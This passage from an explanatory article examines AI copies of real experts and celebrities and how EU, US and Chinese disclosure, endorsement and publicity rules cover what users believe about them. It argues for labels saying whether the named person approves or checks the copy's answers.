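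Consent can still help users indirectly. A person who has to agree to being copied can ask to test the copy first, insist on certain sources or threaten to leave. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the reading service Rebind. He told Times Higher Education that the service inserts its experts' commentary word for word into conversations with readers and credits it to them. Kaag has an interest in making Rebind look good, but a reader who gets his actual words doesn't have to guess whether he would agree with them. Publicity law doesn't require Rebind to quote its experts, though; the company chose to design the service that way.

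After a person dies, Article 994 of China's Civil Code lets close relatives act against certain harms to that person's interests, such as their name, likeness and reputation. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI uses that infringe those interests and on what providers must do once someone notifies them. Shi and DiFranzo point out that these rules protect the person being copied, while a family choosing a university needs help recognizing unsuitable advice. Relatives could stop a copy of Zhang Xuefeng from insulting people in his name, but they wouldn't normally know if it had recommended the wrong degree to a stranger.

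Shi and DiFranzo distinguish approval of a reconstruction from approval of a particular task or of indefinite use. They found warnings on Xiaohongshu about videos in which an AI version of Zhang predicted essay topics for the national exam. A relative who was happy for a copy to explain how Zhang compared degrees might well object to those predictions. Users would therefore learn very little from the label "Approved by the family" unless it specified what the family had approved.

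### Which laws require a company to disclose AI?

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Under its first paragraph, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Providers must give this information clearly and no later than the first interaction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* notes that the Act doesn't prescribe a specific interface. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

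A caller who hears Lennybot's cloned voice would need to be told that it is an AI. A subscriber to Matthew AI might not, because the name arguably makes this obvious. If so, the company could comply without adding a notice.

The Act separately requires deployers, meaning businesses and others that use an AI system professionally, to disclose that deepfakes are artificial. It defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A coach's company that publishes a lifelike AI video of the coach would have to label it. This duty does not cover text-only copies, such as those on Onix, but the rule on direct interaction still applies to them.

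Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This is the closest the article comes to the approval belief, because the exemption depends on human review. But review removes the notice instead of adding information to it, so readers don't find out who reviewed the text.

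The European Commission proposed a transition period for only one duty in Article 50, putting machine-readable marks in generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Those marks help software detect AI content, but someone in a conversation can't learn from them what the named person thinks.

#### California and New York

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Jones Walker. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation it must remind the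 user that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's companion law has applied since November 2025, whether or not anyone would be misled. At the start of an interaction, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, and they must repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day. The law defines companions partly by whether they remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An AI copy of a relationship coach could fit that description. The Circle bot probably wouldn't be covered, because both states exclude tools used for internal business purposes.

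New York also has a law on "synthetic performers" in advertisements, in force since June 2026. Advertisers who know that an ad contains one must disclose it conspicuously. But the definition covers only digital performers whom viewers wouldn't recognize as a specific real performer. An advertiser that uses a digital Hugh Jackman needs his consent, but this law doesn't require it to tell viewers that he is digital. Legislators may have been thinking mainly of actors' jobs. The omission is odd from a viewer's perspective, because a familiar face is more likely than an invented one to suggest that a real person made the recommendation.

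#### China

China's labeling measures, which took effect in September 2025, divide responsibility for labeling among AI service providers, the platforms that distribute content and the people who post it. They require visible labels on many kinds of generated content and hidden marks in the files. Dividing responsibility this way suits fake videos, which can lose their labels as they move between apps. It is less useful to someone who has installed a copy of Zhang at home and knows it is software.

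### Rules about payment and endorsement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how it applies that ban to recommendations in advertising. Endorsers must disclose a connection to the seller if the audience wouldn't expect one and knowing about it might affect how much weight they give the recommendation. Mark Hyman's stake in the testing company that his AI copy suggested looks like such a connection.

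The guides also come closer to addressing the fidelity belief than any of the laws on AI labels. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience, and advertisers may keep using it only while they have good reason to believe the endorser still holds those views. Suppose a doctor praised a supplement in a 2019 article and has since changed her mind. If her AI copy recommends the supplement based on that article, the company would have trouble justifying the recommendation as her current opinion.

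These protections cover only marketing, and the guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and aren't themselves binding. A copy's advice about a divorce or a job offer usually isn't an advertisement, so a company doesn't have to show that the named person would agree with it. It also isn't settled when a sentence a model writes in a private conversation counts as an endorsement. EU consumer law has a partial equivalent, under which hiding the commercial intent of a practice can be misleading, whether or not AI is involved.

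The FTC's impersonation rule is even narrower. Since April 2024 it has banned pretending to be a business or government agency. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. The extension could help against the fake professors who sold supplements on TikTok, but it would do little about an AI copy that the real professor had licensed.

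Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has also prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. The law mainly addresses whether a professional is present, though it could also cover false suggestions that one has reviewed the advice. Onix doesn't call its copies "doctors," which fits the law, but a doctor's name and photograph might give a similar impression. AB 489 doesn't require companies to say who, if anyone, has checked an answer.

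The table shows which beliefs each rule addresses when it applies. "Indirectly" means the rule limits false claims without requiring a notice on the subject.

| Rule | Presence | Approval | Fidelity | Purpose or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on direct interaction | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| EU deepfake duty | Yes, for images, audio and video | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Yes, if users would be misled or are known minors | No | No | No |
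| New York companion law | Yes, with reminders | No | No | No |
| New York synthetic performer law | Not for recognizable people | No | No | No |
| China's labeling measures | Yes | No | No | No |
| FTC Endorsement Guides | No | Indirectly, in marketing | Indirectly, in marketing | Unexpected connections to the seller |
| California AB 489 | Indirectly, for health advice | Indirectly, for health advice | No | No |
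| Publicity laws and China's Article 994 | No | No | No | No |

The publicity laws have no entries because they give rights to the named person or their family, and users can benefit only indirectly.

The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires ads to name their sponsors. If an advertiser uses personal data to target an ad, recipients must also get an explanation of how it chose them. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes it as a model for adding a statement of purpose to the notice that Article 50 requires. For an AI copy of a doctor, the equivalent notice would name the company behind it and the products that company earns money from, and explain how the copy uses what patients have told it.

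### Companies deny approval where few users look

Some products already disclose more than these laws require. AI Andrew's terms, for example, contradict both the approval and fidelity beliefs. But users have to open the terms to learn this, just as Grammarly's customers had to open a support page, while the name that encourages those beliefs stays on the screen.

Delphi promises that its copies will disclose that they are AI "if asked", which wouldn't be enough where the EU or New York rules require a notice at the start. Delphi could comply by adding one line at the top of the conversation. Onix's description of its guidance as "built from real experts" would be harder to regulate because it is broadly true that experts supplied material, though a subscriber may think they supplied the answer.

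Superhuman used a similar distinction to defend Expert Review. Government Technology reports that a spokesperson said the feature "doesn't claim endorsement." Kaag called this sort of defense "garbage" and argued that the company used scholars' names to make AI feedback seem more credible. Kaag's criticism is about the whole design, and a regulator who looked only for false statements might find none.

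### The case for a simple label

Identity labels are worth keeping, even though critics have good evidence that labels rarely change how persuasive a chatbot is when people already know it is one. A label costs almost nothing, and mistaking a chatbot for a human can affect many people even if it is rare. If a service has 10 million users and 2% think they are talking to a human, a label could correct 200,000 people while hardly changing the average user's behavior.

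People may also have a right to know what they are talking to, even if they would follow the same advice either way. Someone who tells a secret to an AI they believe is a famous coach has been misled about who they are confiding in. A label lets them decide beforehand whether to share it. Labels could also be more valuable in a social media feed than in a chat, because viewers there often can't tell who or what made a video. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested only direct conversations and doesn't extend its criticism to feeds.

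Simple labels are also easier to enforce. An inspector can open an app and see whether it identifies itself as AI. Checking a statement of purpose requires access to the system's instructions and the company's finances, and a dishonest company may leave something out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this problem and conclude that purpose disclosures should be binding, open to audit, and used alongside identity labels.

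A company could treat the "AI" label as permission to imply anything else about its product. If a subscriber complains that the expert never gave the advice, the company can point to the label. The EU and California rules differ, but both add to this problem because they can excuse a company from giving adults any notice when its product is obviously artificial. The rules were written to prevent users from mistaking a machine for a person, and a copy with "AI" in its name already meets that requirement.

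A required statement about approval would keep much of the label's simplicity. It would say whether the named person checks answers before users see them, and a regulator could ask the company for its review records. Fidelity is harder to describe in one sentence because it varies from answer to answer, but an inspector could at least check that words in quotation marks came from the person. Neither requirement would have forced Grammarly to reveal how its model worked. The approval statement would have required it to write "Julia Angwin has not seen this suggestion" next to "Sharpen the opening," which might have led the company to question why it was using her name.
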